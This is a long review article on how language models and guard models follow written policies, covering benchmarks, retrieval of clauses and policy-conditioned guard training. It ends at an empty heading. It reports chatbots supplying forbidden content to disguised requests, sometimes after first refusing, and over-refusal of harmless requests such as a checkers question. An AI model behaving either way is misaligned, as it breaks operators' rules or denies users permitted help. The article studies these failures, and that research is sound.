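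Surge AI listed six scores for HANDBOOK.md and six for ComplexConstraints at the same time. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the HANDBOOK.md list but is missing from the ComplexConstraints list, and GPT-6 Astra is missing from the HANDBOOK.md list. Surge AI may not have tested every model on both benchmarks. If it did, skill at satisfying interdependent rules in one reply only partly carries over to following a handbook through a long task.

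### The number of rules

Most research on the number of rules uses a simpler task, in which a model writes one piece of text that must meet many requirements at once. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, a 2025 paper by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given 500.

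That limit is already out of date. In May 2026 Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI models, repeated the test with newer models. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, current models included all 500 words, and GPT-5.5 included about 99% of a 5,000-word list. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to drop words at around 750.

These scores give the share of rules a model followed, which is more lenient than strict pass@1. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured the share of short essays that met every rule. Five of the rules were always the same, such as a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words.

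| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

Adding rules gave the model more chances to fail and also made it less reliable on each rule. Claude Sonnet 5 met all 40 rules in 23.8% of essays, but it would have done so in about 77% (0.938⁴) if it had stayed as reliable per rule as it was with 10 rules. Its reliability fell even though the average rule was probably easier in the longer lists. The five fixed rules made up half of the shortest list but only an eighth of the list of 40.

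Eliav also tried writing the rules as bullet points, plain lines, prose and tables. The format made little difference for most models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose and tables once there were 40 rules. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two others and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5. An operator would have to test such choices on the model it uses.

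Models can fail with far fewer rules if the rules are harder. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 requirements for a single text, such as avoiding a given letter throughout or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5 did best, but its success rate fell below 50% at seven requirements, and twelve of the models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

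Vasileva found that failures on different requirements were nearly independent within each model. Dropping one troublesome rule therefore wouldn't improve compliance with the others, so the model has to become more reliable on each rule. Asking it to plan first had no effect. Letting it correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed only one or two more requirements before success fell below 50%.

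The two studies of GPT-5.5 suggest how much the kind of rule matters. The model included about 99% of 5,000 required words in one study, but met only 80% of Vasileva's requirements in the other, even though it never had more than twelve. A writer can forget about a required word after inserting it, but has to keep avoiding a letter or tracking an exact count until the last sentence.

In company policies, most rules are irrelevant to any given case. A refund might depend on four rules out of hundreds. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) offers some evidence that the number of rules in use matters as well as the total number. In its experiment, GPT-4o mini had to replace certain words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. It could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so only the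 direction of this result is likely to hold for current models.

*AGENTIF* (2025) gives a more realistic picture because it uses instructions from real agents. These average 1,723 words and contain about 12 requirements each, including conditional ones and rules for using tools. According to Kutomanov's review of earlier research, even the best model in that study followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting long instructions into several shorter tasks. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and the rise in the HANDBOOK.md scores suggests that current ones would do better.

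The scoring method can hide such failures. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once, and every model got worse as the number grew. Kutomanov reports that with ten instructions, an LLM judge marked 65.7% of answers as fully correct, while a program checking the same requirements marked 21.3%. Scores from LLM judges, including those for ComplexConstraints, may therefore be too generous when there are many rules to check.

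### The length of the document

A long document could also be hard to follow simply because the relevant sentence is difficult to find. In a second experiment, Eliav generated an encyclopedia of imaginary solar systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the facts from training. The models had to answer questions about it from extracts of roughly 2,000 to 512,000 tokens.

Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. Results varied more on longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38% right when the text was in plain lines and between 82% and 87% in the other formats. Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87% at 512,000 tokens. Almost all the handbooks in HANDBOOK.md are shorter than 64,000 tokens, so current models should easily find a fact in them when told what to look for.

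A customer's words often differ from the policy's. A customer who writes that a laptop "arrived with a cracked screen" hasn't used the word "defective", and the agent has to connect the two to find the 90-day limit. Kutomanov's review describes NoLiMa, a 2025 test in which the question and the sentence that answers it share no important words. With 32,000 tokens of text, 11 of the 13 models were less than half as accurate as on short texts. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%. These models are old too, but the test is closer to applying a policy than looking up a named star is.

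Eliav also asked the models to confirm false statements about the encyclopedia, much as a customer might claim that the shop allows returns for 60 days. The models agreed with the false statement at most 8.3% of the time in any combination of model, format and length. But they declined to answer more often as the text got longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in 14% of cases at 16,000 tokens and 70% at 64,000. A chatbot that declined to answer would leave customers without the real policy, though it would avoid stating a false one.

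Rules can also lose their effect over a long conversation, even if the document is short. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a 2026 test in which models had to keep to users' requirements for 50 turns. Between the first and last turns, compliance fell by more than 11% when there was a single requirement and by more than 38% when there were several. In an earlier 20-turn test, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points on average. This supports the view of Panavas and colleagues that a rule's influence fades with distance, at least for rules that arrive during a chat.

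### Requests that the policy forbids

Policies permit some things and forbid others, and models may follow one kind of rule better than the other. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots for eight fictional organizations, including a carmaker, a bank and a health provider. Each chatbot's prompt listed what it could help with and what it had to refuse. The health provider's chatbot, for instance, could give clinic locations but not diagnoses.

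The researchers used 5,920 questions of four kinds. Some were plainly allowed and some plainly forbidden. Others looked forbidden but were allowed, such as an urgent question about a colleague with chest pain that asks only for the emergency unit's phone number and entrance. The rest disguised a forbidden request, for example as a hypothetical scenario. The table shows the percentage of questions each model handled correctly, for four of the seven main models.

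| Model | Plainly allowed | Allowed but looks forbidden | Plainly forbidden | Forbidden but disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 92.8 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.8 | 96.6 | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 92.4 | 26.9 | 17.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.3 | 82.6 | 39.6 | 18.6 |

The low scores on forbidden questions partly reflect strict scoring. To pass, a chatbot had to refuse explicitly as well as comply with the policy. If someone asked the carmaker's chatbot to compare the company's cars with a rival's, it could fail by describing only the company's cars, even though this broke no rule. GPT-5 also ran at its minimal reasoning setting, which may explain why it did so badly.

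Many of the failures were real violations, though. Choi, Lee and colleagues found that open-weight models had simply complied in 80% to 83% of their failed answers to disguised requests. The proprietary models more often refused at first and then supplied the forbidden content anyway, which accounted for 61% to 65% of their failures.

On τ²-bench, by contrast, GPT 5.4 did better at refusing changes than at making them. An agent can pass many of τ²-bench's refusal tasks by leaving the database alone, whatever it says to the customer, while a chatbot in Compass is graded on what it says. Making a permitted change in τ²-bench also takes several correct steps, whereas answering a permitted question in Compass may take only one. Neither result supports a general claim that models handle permissions better than prohibitions.

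In Compass, strengthening the prompt with an instruction to immediately refuse forbidden questions changed most of the chatbots' scores by less than three points. Adding eight worked examples raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on disguised requests from 20% to 34%, but lowered its score on allowed questions that looked forbidden from 93% to 87%. Choi, Lee and colleagues also put a small guard model in front of each chatbot to screen the questions. The chatbots then handled about 97% of plainly forbidden questions and 54% to 61% of disguised ones correctly, but the guard model blocked well over half of the allowed questions that looked forbidden.

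## Does it help to retrieve the relevant clauses and reason over them?

With retrieval, an operator shows the model only the policy clauses that seem to apply, not the whole document. Few studies compare the two approaches directly, and their results disagree. Retrieval roughly doubled one agent's success with a bank's large knowledge base, but a small guard model judged actions more accurately with every policy in its prompt than with only the retrieved ones. In both studies, the models often failed even when they had exactly the right text.

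### The retrieval pipeline

Retrieval usually takes four steps.

1. Software splits the policy document into chunks, such as single clauses or short passages.
2. It builds an index of the chunks. A keyword index records which words each chunk contains. An embedding index stores a list of numbers for each chunk, calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. It ranks the chunks by how well they match the case and selects the best k.
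4. The model reads the selected chunks along with the case and makes a decision.

*CTRAG* (2026), a study of automated compliance checking, got its most consistent results by retrieving four small chunks (k = 4). Larger chunks brought in irrelevant text, which made the evidence harder to find and use. But small chunks can separate a policy's rules from their exceptions.

An agent can also repeat the last two steps by writing a new query after reading the first results. In the simulated bank that Shi and colleagues built, each search returned ten documents, and agents using an embedding index averaged about ten searches per task.

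### A missing exception

Suppose a customer of the invented shop wants to return a tablet after 40 days because the screen has stopped working. R3 allows returns of defective items for 90 days, so the shop should give a refund. But the software searches for "tablet return after 40 days" and fetches only R2, the 14-day limit for electronics, so the model refuses the refund.

The refusal follows correctly from the text the model had. Thinking for longer would probably not help, because nothing in R2 indicates that R3 exists. Conversely, if the tablet cost $240 and the software fetched R3 but not R4, the agent would issue the refund without a manager's approval. The shop could reduce the risk by keeping all four rules in one chunk, or by adding "unless the item is defective (see R3)" to R2.

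The risk grows with the number of clauses a case requires. Recall is the share of the needed clauses that retrieval finds. If it finds each one with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of finding all m of them is

P(all found) = rᵐ

If a retriever has a 95% chance of finding each relevant clause, independently of the others, it has an 81% chance of finding all four clauses when four are needed. The bank's tasks require about 19 documents on average, and at the same rate the chance of finding all 19 is only 38%.

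Actual recall at the bank was far below 95%. With the same embedding index, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the documents it needed and GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off found 28%, so the queries an agent writes matter as well as the index. If misses were independent, an agent with 57% recall would almost never find all 19 documents. Opus still completed 18% of tasks, partly because some tasks need far fewer documents and misses tend to cluster. The formula is a poor forecast of the success rate, but it shows why recall that sounds high can be inadequate.

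Shi and colleagues also simulated perfect retrieval by putting exactly the required documents in the prompt. Opus still completed only 39.7% of tasks, about twice its rate with embedding search. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and get a higher credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a limit increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to handle the requests in the right order. Many agents handled them in the order in which the customer made them.

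### Training a guard model to choose the policy

Search software ranks text by similarity, so it can return clauses that don't apply and miss ones that do but use different words. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to choose the relevant policies itself. The model reads the record of an agent's run and a list of policies, each with a short description of when it applies. It then calls a tool to get the full text of up to five policies, explains its judgment, and labels the run safe or unsafe.

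The researchers used a language model to write more than 20,000 agent runs for training, and paired each run with an applicable policy, an explanation and a correct label. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples taught the routine to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for using the right format, fetching the right policy and giving the right label. Each example mixed the right policy with unrelated and fake ones and changed their order and identifiers, so the model couldn't learn to pick a policy by either.

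The researchers tested the guard model on 7,369 recorded runs from six benchmarks. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe runs the guard model flagged, FP is the number of safe runs it flagged, and FN is the number of unsafe runs it missed. The trained model averaged 88.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the 19 other systems, averaged 84.2, and the best specialized guard model averaged 79.7.

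One benchmark contains only unsafe runs, so a guard model that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it. Without that benchmark, the lead over the best other system shrinks only from 4.0 points to 3.6. A bigger problem is that the general-purpose models received a shared safety instruction instead of the policy library. Claude might have done as well or better with the same policies. DynaGuard-4B, a guard model that did receive them, averaged 76.5.

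Most of the improvement came from SFT, which raised the original model's average from 58.5 to 87.0. A version trained without the selection step scored 85.8, so selecting a policy added about 2.3 points. During reinforcement learning, the share of runs in which the model fetched the right policy rose from about 94.4% to 98.5%. Some of that gain may have come from fetching more policies, since the model went from 1.9 per run to 3.2 and the reward didn't penalize extra ones.

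Each training run also has just one reference policy, and the method assumes that the library contains an applicable policy. The defective tablet case is harder because the model has to find two rules and recognize that one replaces the other.

### Routing down a tree

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in a tree that an operator can edit. The top level divides them into content, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. At each branch, a guard model with about 2 billion weights scores the descriptions of the options below and follows the one with the highest score. When it reaches one of the 73 end points, it reads the rules stored there, usually those of one law or one company's terms, and labels the agent's action.

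The model is fast because it produces scores directly, without writing out any reasoning. A full review takes about 240 milliseconds, including a separate decision on whether to allow the action. The model correctly labelled 93.7% of 7,033 cases as safe or unsafe. A model of the same size that writes its answer as text was about as accurate, at 93.4%, but took almost nine times as long.

The tree added little accuracy. The model reached the correct leaf in 93.1% of 1,000 test cases, compared with 92.4% when it chose from a list of all 73 leaves in one step, and the gap could be due to chance. The task was also easier than finding the rules for a customer's request, because the software calling the guard model had to specify the type of review and, for legal compliance reviews, which law or company policy applied.

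### Looking up rules only when needed

Both of these guard models select a policy for every case. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let a chat model decide whether to look anything up, in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. The model can use a tool to search a document of 107 general safety rules in 21 categories, such as violence and invasion of privacy.

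They first tried this on three Qwen3 models without further training. When software retrieved rules for every request and added them to the prompt, the models often matched harmless requests to a forbidden category and refused them. Letting the model decide whether to retrieve rules gave a better balance, but it still refused too often. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over several benchmarks.

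| Set-up | Safe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| One-sentence reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| STAR-1 training, no lookup | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| Lookup tool, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Lookup tool, after SFT | 97.2% | 15.0% |
| Lookup tool, after SFT and reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% |

STAR-1 trains a model on written reasoning about safety rules, an approach that began with deliberative alignment. When asked "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", one model trained this way treated the question as possible harassment and refused. The model with the lookup tool gave advice on checkers.

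These results may be too favourable because the same guard model, Qwen3Guard, scored responses during both reinforcement learning and the final tests. The trained model may partly have learned to produce responses that Qwen3Guard accepts.

Reinforcement learning also made the model look up rules more and more often. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each lookup on a sensitive but harmless request. Within 50 training steps, the model had stopped looking up rules for those requests altogether. Their alternative gives more weight to whichever choice is rarer among several attempts at the same request:

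wᵢ ∝ √(G / Nᵢ)

G is the number of attempts, and Nᵢ is the number that made the same choice as attempt i about whether to look up rules. If eight attempts out of ten used the tool, each of the other two gets twice the weight of each of those eight. This weighting reduced lookups and raised the smallest model's score on general reasoning tests from 76.5 to 79.1. It also raised that model's rate of unnecessary refusals from 4.4% to 6.0%, so the large drop in refusals came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

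Letting the model decide whether to look up a rule works better for general safety rules than for refund rules. A model can usually recognize that a question about checkers is harmless without reading the policy, but it can't guess that a shop accepts returns of defective items for 90 days. If it is confident in the wrong limit, it won't look up the right one.

### Reasoning from clause to case

Once a model has the relevant clauses, it can work through them in writing before deciding. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment in Language Models with Policy Reasoning Traces*, used AI-generated policy reasoning traces to show models how to do this. Each trace goes through a case step by step and compares it with specific clauses. Experts could write such traces, but that would be expensive.

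The traces helped both in the prompt and as training data. They made open-weight and commercial models significantly better at judging whether cases complied with HIPAA and the GDPR, and helped them cite the right clauses. Citations make a judgment easier to check but don't prove it right, as the agents' mistaken reports in HANDBOOK.md showed.

Reasoning made a large difference at the simulated bank. When given exactly the documents it needed, GPT-5.2 completed 15.7% of tasks with reasoning turned off and 32.7% with reasoning set to high. On HANDBOOK.md, raising the reasoning setting helped only slightly, but the models tested there already reasoned by default.

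Reasoning first doesn't always help guard models that make a single judgment. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) trained guard models to judge images under varying policies. Models that answered directly did consistently better than models that reasoned first, and cost less to run. Judging an image usually takes fewer steps than reorganizing someone's bank accounts, which may explain the different result.

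### All rules together or one at a time

A guard model can check a case against all the rules at once or against each one separately. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) compares 13 methods on 225 requests that a technology company's staff might send to an AI system. All nine policies are prohibitions, such as not asking for access to session cookies. Each noncompliant request breaks exactly one policy, and many compliant requests contain words from the policies or resemble a violation.

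The simplest method puts all nine policies in one prompt. Another asks the model about each policy separately. A third also asks about them separately, but it first has the model list the steps needed to carry out the request, then asks whether those steps are associated with the forbidden action. The table shows how often each model either approved a compliant request or named the one policy that a request broke.

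| Model | All policies together | One at a time | One at a time, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 55.1% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 26.7% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% | 0% | 53.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 13.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 40.4% |

Even the best of these scores is only about what a program would get by approving every request, because about 53% of the requests were compliant. But that program would never catch a violation, while gpt-oss-120B correctly identified the broken policy in more than half of the noncompliant requests.

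Separate checks did badly because they gave the model nine chances to raise a false alarm. When gpt-oss-120B checked one policy at a time, it approved only 41% of the compliant requests. If the checks were independent and equally reliable, each one was right about 90.5% of the time, since

0.905⁹ ≈ 0.41

Llama 3.1 8B classified every request as a policy violation until Cisneros-Velarde reworded the question. Methods in which the model wrote arguments for and against compliance before answering generally did worse than simpler ones. The only model in the study trained to reason before answering, gpt-oss-120B, did best with all the policies in a single prompt. All six models are old or small by current standards, and the nine short policies fit easily in a prompt, so the result may not hold for a long handbook.

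Checking each rule separately also works badly when one rule makes an exception to another. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a guard model on reasoning that considers each policy separately, and a second model checks that the reasoning about one policy doesn't refer to any other. This suits independent prohibitions, but a guard model that considered R2 by itself would object to refunding the defective tablet on day 40, even if it was also given R3. To use this method, the shop would have to rewrite R2 to cover only non-defective electronics.

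### Retrieval or the whole document

Three studies directly compare retrieval with supplying the full text. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), models check nondisclosure agreements against an organization's policies, but the retrieval step picks paragraphs from the agreement, not clauses from the policies. The comparison therefore shows only whether a shorter text makes the judgment easier.

| Study and model | Measure | With retrieval | With the full text |
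|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed | 23–26% | About 12% |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | Tasks completed | 13–16% | About 12% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2-billion-weight guard model | Correct safety labels | 66–69% | 79% |
| *PolicyGuard*, best retrieval result | F1 score | 42.5 | 42.2–42.9 |

The bank's knowledge base has about 195,000 tokens, and most of it is irrelevant to any one task. GPT-5.2 did much better when it searched the knowledge base, while Gemini 3 Pro improved only a little. Newer models may handle the full text better.

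Bad routing doesn't explain the guard model's lower score with retrieval, because the model still labelled only 67% of cases correctly when Hu and colleagues gave it the correct leaf. With all 73 leaves in the prompt, it caught 39 of 50 unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 7 of 36 safe ones. When it used the tree, it caught 22 unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 1 safe one. Where violations are rare, the extra false alarms from including every leaf could outweigh the benefit. The comparison covers only 86 cases, so the true difference could be close to zero.

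In the contract study, the models' main fault was reporting violations that weren't there, and retrieval didn't fix it. *PolicyGuard* proposes a system that combines language models with formal logic, and that system scored 73.7.

These results give an operator little reason to retrieve clauses from a policy of a few dozen pages. Current models can find a fact in a text of that length almost every time, and retrieval could miss an exception. Retrieval is more likely to help when there are hundreds of documents.

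Retrieval can also save money. *Policy Central* (2026) looks for conflicts between documents in a police department's library. Its retrieval method compares only passages that an index rates as similar, and it covered 78 documents in five minutes for $13. A more exhaustive method would take about an hour and cost $40 to $80 to compare just one procedure with the rest of the library. However, the retrieval method can miss conflicts between passages that score below its similarity threshold.

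Retrieving clauses instead of including the whole policy in the prompt may save less money than the reduction in tokens suggests, because providers often charge less for text that repeats from one request to the next, which would include a fixed policy document. Searching also takes time. At the bank, agents that searched the files with typed commands completed more tasks on average than those using an index, but they ran about 29 commands per task and typically took 6.6 seconds longer per turn than agents with an embedding index.

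Both approaches make updates easy, since the operator can edit the text without retraining the model. With retrieval, the operator also has to update the index and remove outdated copies.

A model may still fail to apply the new text correctly. Hu and colleagues changed rules in ways that should have reversed the guard model's judgment in 30 cases. When it had to choose between "compliant" and "violation", it was right both before and after the change in only 21 of them. After they shortened a data retention limit from 90 days to 30, it still answered "compliant" in all six affected cases. Adding one level of categories to the tree also lowered the share of cases that reached the right leaf from 95% to 86%.

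## Can models be trained to apply any policy they are given?

Retrieval and longer reasoning leave a model's weights unchanged, but a developer can also train the model to get better at applying rules in general. The training data pairs many different policies with cases to decide, so the model can reliably get the answers right only by reading the policy in the prompt. If the skill carries over to policies outside the training data, an operator can change a rule by editing the policy, without further training.

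Several groups have trained guard models to apply whatever policy they are given. These models handle new rules and new domains fairly well, but do much worse when the cases, or the way the rules combine, differ from the training data. One study found that a small agent can also learn to respect limits that vary from task to task.

### Why one policy is not enough

A model trained under a single policy does not need to read it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed this with guard models that judge images. The researchers took about 60 harmful images and used an image editor to make a harmless copy of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled all the images under five policies, which ranged from one that allowed every image to one that banned even a kiss.

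The researchers trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under one policy at a time. After supervised fine-tuning on the permissive policy, the model labeled every image safe regardless of the policy in its prompt, so it scored 100% on that policy and zero on the other four. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised the model's F1 score on that policy from 70 to 84 but lowered its accuracy on the permissive one from 47% to 41%. Reinforcement learning under the permissive policy reduced performance on the other policies less, but it raised accuracy on the permissive policy only to 50%.

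Training on somewhat varied policies was not enough either. Piao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on an existing set of images whose policies differ in which of nine fixed categories they ban. On the five new policies, the trained model averaged 45.6, slightly below its 48.7 before training. Training on edited pairs of images raised the average to 49.4, but with so few images, a gain of less than a point over the untrained model could easily be due to chance. The version trained without edited pairs scored 62.5 and 39.5 on two further sets of policies in *PolicyShiftGuard*, so a model's score on one set is a poor guide to its score on another.

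### How DynaGuard learns from 40,000 policies

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model for company chatbots on far more varied policies. They created the training data in four steps.

1. People wrote about 500 rules on subjects such as discounts, privacy law and tone. Three language models helped expand these to 5,000, and people removed the ambiguous ones. A typical rule is "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days".
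2. Software combined rules on related themes into policies, usually of three or four rules but sometimes of dozens. A language model reworded the rules, which brought the number of distinct policies to 40,000.
3. A language model wrote a conversation for each policy between an invented customer and an invented company's chatbot. Some of the customers try to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule.
4. GPT-4o checked the conversation against each rule separately. If the chatbot had broken any rule, the example counted as a violation.

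The last step makes the labels more reliable. A language model judges one rule more accurately than a long list, so GPT-4o had an easier task than the guard model, which has to consider all the rules together. People checked 743 of the harder examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

The researchers added 40,000 examples from four safety datasets, rewritten as policies, and used SFT on the combined set. In a third of the examples, the model also learned to write out its reasoning before the verdict. They followed this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model judges the same case several times. Each answer gets a score relative to the others:

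A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

R is the reward for one answer, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that case. Suppose the model answers a case eight times and gets six right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets A ≈ 0.58 and each wrong one gets A ≈ −1.73. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely. If the model gets a case right every time, or wrong every time, A is zero for every answer and the case has no direct effect. The model therefore learns mainly from cases it judges inconsistently.

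### Results on new rules

The test set, part of a collection called DynaBench, has 543 conversations that people planned by hand. None of its rules appear in the training data, and its policies are longer, with a median of 10 rules. The table shows F1 scores for one small model, Qwen3-4B, after different kinds of training. WildGuard is a test of general safety.

| Training data and method | New company rules (DynaBench) | General safety (WildGuard) |
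|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| Safety data, SFT with reasoning, then GRPO | 33.3 | 79.6 |
| Company policies, SFT on verdicts only | 75.9 | 53.2 |
| Company policies, SFT with reasoning, then GRPO | 75.4 | 68.0 |
| Both kinds of data, SFT with reasoning, then GRPO | 71.8 | 74.5 |

Training on varied company policies helped the model a great deal with new company rules and also improved its general safety score, while training on safety data barely helped with company rules. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the verdicts was enough for company rules. Adding reasoning and reinforcement learning made no difference there but helped with the less familiar safety cases. SFT also produced most of the gain in the guard model that Jiang and colleagues trained to select its own clauses.

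The rise in F1 score from 26.7 to about 75 exaggerates how much the model learned about applying rules. Almost half the test conversations contain a violation, so a guard model that flagged every conversation would score about 66. The untrained model must have missed most violations, and part of the gain may come from flagging more conversations. That doesn't explain all of it, though, because the 8-billion-parameter version, DynaGuard-8B, classified about 80% of conversations correctly in a test reported in *AdaGuard*, where guessing would get about half right.

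Hoover and colleagues also tried the guard model on instructions from IFEval, a test of whether chat models follow precise requests about the form of an answer. When a reply broke an instruction, the guard model explained why and the chat model tried again. This raised the chat model's accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%. Three older guard models, trained on fixed categories of harm, did not improve its accuracy.

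### Whether the guard model uses the policy

A guard model could do well on such tests without reading the policy closely, because some conduct breaks almost any company's rules. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) checked for this by deleting only the rule that a conversation had broken, which changes the correct verdict to "safe". For example, if the invented shop deleted R4, a guard model should stop flagging a $240 refund made without a manager's approval.

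DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, which wasn't trained to apply policies, did so in 64%, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Qwen3-4B catches few violations to begin with. Even so, DynaGuard-8B would often keep enforcing a rule that an operator had dropped.

The order of the rules also affected accuracy, though it shouldn't have. When Li and colleagues rearranged the list of rules, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on GuardSet-X, another benchmark of written policies, dropped from 81.7% to 74.2%.

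To prevent this, they trained their own guard model, LPG-4B, on rule lists in varied orders. They also required it to name the broken rules whenever it reported a violation. LPG-4B scored 96.9% on GuardSet-X, against 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B, but its training data included examples from that benchmark. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, where both models had trained on related data, LPG-4B led by only 72.2% to 71.8%. It is half the size of DynaGuard-8B, so it takes less compute to run.

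*AdaGuard* deals with the problem more directly by including in its training data the same record of an agent's behaviour under two versions of a policy. A changed limit, permission or exception reverses the correct verdict, so a model that ignores the policy gets one of the two wrong. In the invented shop, a refund for a working laptop on day 17 breaks version 1, which allows 14 days, but complies with version 2, which allows 21.

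### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released two guard models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that read a policy in the prompt and reason about it before labelling content. Operators can download the weights and run the models on their own computers. OpenAI reports in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the training made both models better at judging a text under several policies at once.

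| Model | Texts labelled correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, before this training | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before this training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| OpenAI's internal guard model | 52.2% |

These scores are low partly because a text counts as wrong if any of its labels is wrong. Training still raised them substantially and brought the smaller model level with GPT-5. But OpenAI doesn't say whether its models had trained on the policies in the test, so the results are weak evidence about how well the models apply unfamiliar policies.

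OpenAI also found that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples of one kind of content can be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy. The guard models are too slow to check everything on a large platform, so OpenAI first uses small classifiers to pick out content for its internal guard model to examine. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends guard models that reason from the policy for subtle judgments, for operators with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

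### Judging agents' actions in new domains

An agent can break a policy through a series of ordinary clicks that would not look harmful in a chat. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) built PolicyGuardBench, the test with conflicting labels that Xiao and Cai examined, for this problem. They started with 733 records of agents using websites for shopping, maps, discussion and software projects. GPT-4o wrote two or three rules for each record, such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". They then paired these rules with records from the same kind of site, which produced about 60,000 cases of one record and one rule.

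Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B produced PolicyGuard-4B, a guard model unrelated to the contract-checking system *PolicyGuard*. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 90.1%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4's 89.8%, and each judgment took around 23 milliseconds. The researchers split the training and test data by record, not by rule, so the model may have seen some of the test rules during training.

A stricter experiment left one kind of website out of training and then tested the model on it. Accuracy averaged 90.8% on the omitted domain and 93.3% on the others. The 2.5-point drop is small for a new domain, but GPT-4o wrote the rules for every domain in the same style, and the model never had to consider two rules together.

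Most of PolicyGuard-4B's mistakes were missed violations, often of limits on a total, such as a budget that several purchases exceed together, or of rules that apply only under certain conditions on a page. When Wen and colleagues used the model to screen a web agent's actions before they took effect, the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 10.2% to 16.3%, so a good guard model evidently can't make up for a weak agent.

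*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger guard model, Qwen3-14B, to judge tool calls. It generated policies by filling in templates for ten types of rule. For example, "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" might become "Each transfer must not exceed $500". Other types cover time windows, access to other people's records and actions that need two approvals. Every violation in the test uses a tool that the policy permits, so the guard model has to check the amount, the record or the circumstances.

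| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Violations let through, familiar groups of scenarios | 19.6% | 8.2% |
| Violations let through, new groups of scenarios | 17.1% | 7.9% |
| Harmless requests blocked, familiar groups | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| Harmless requests blocked, new groups | 2.0% | 5.9% |

The guard model did as well on new groups of scenarios as on familiar ones, but both sets used the same ten types of rule. The guard model adds protection but also blocks more requests. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 5, acting as an agent with the policy in its own prompt, broke the policy in 14.8% of the familiar scenarios designed to cause a violation and refused 8.8% of harmless requests.

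### Where transfer breaks down

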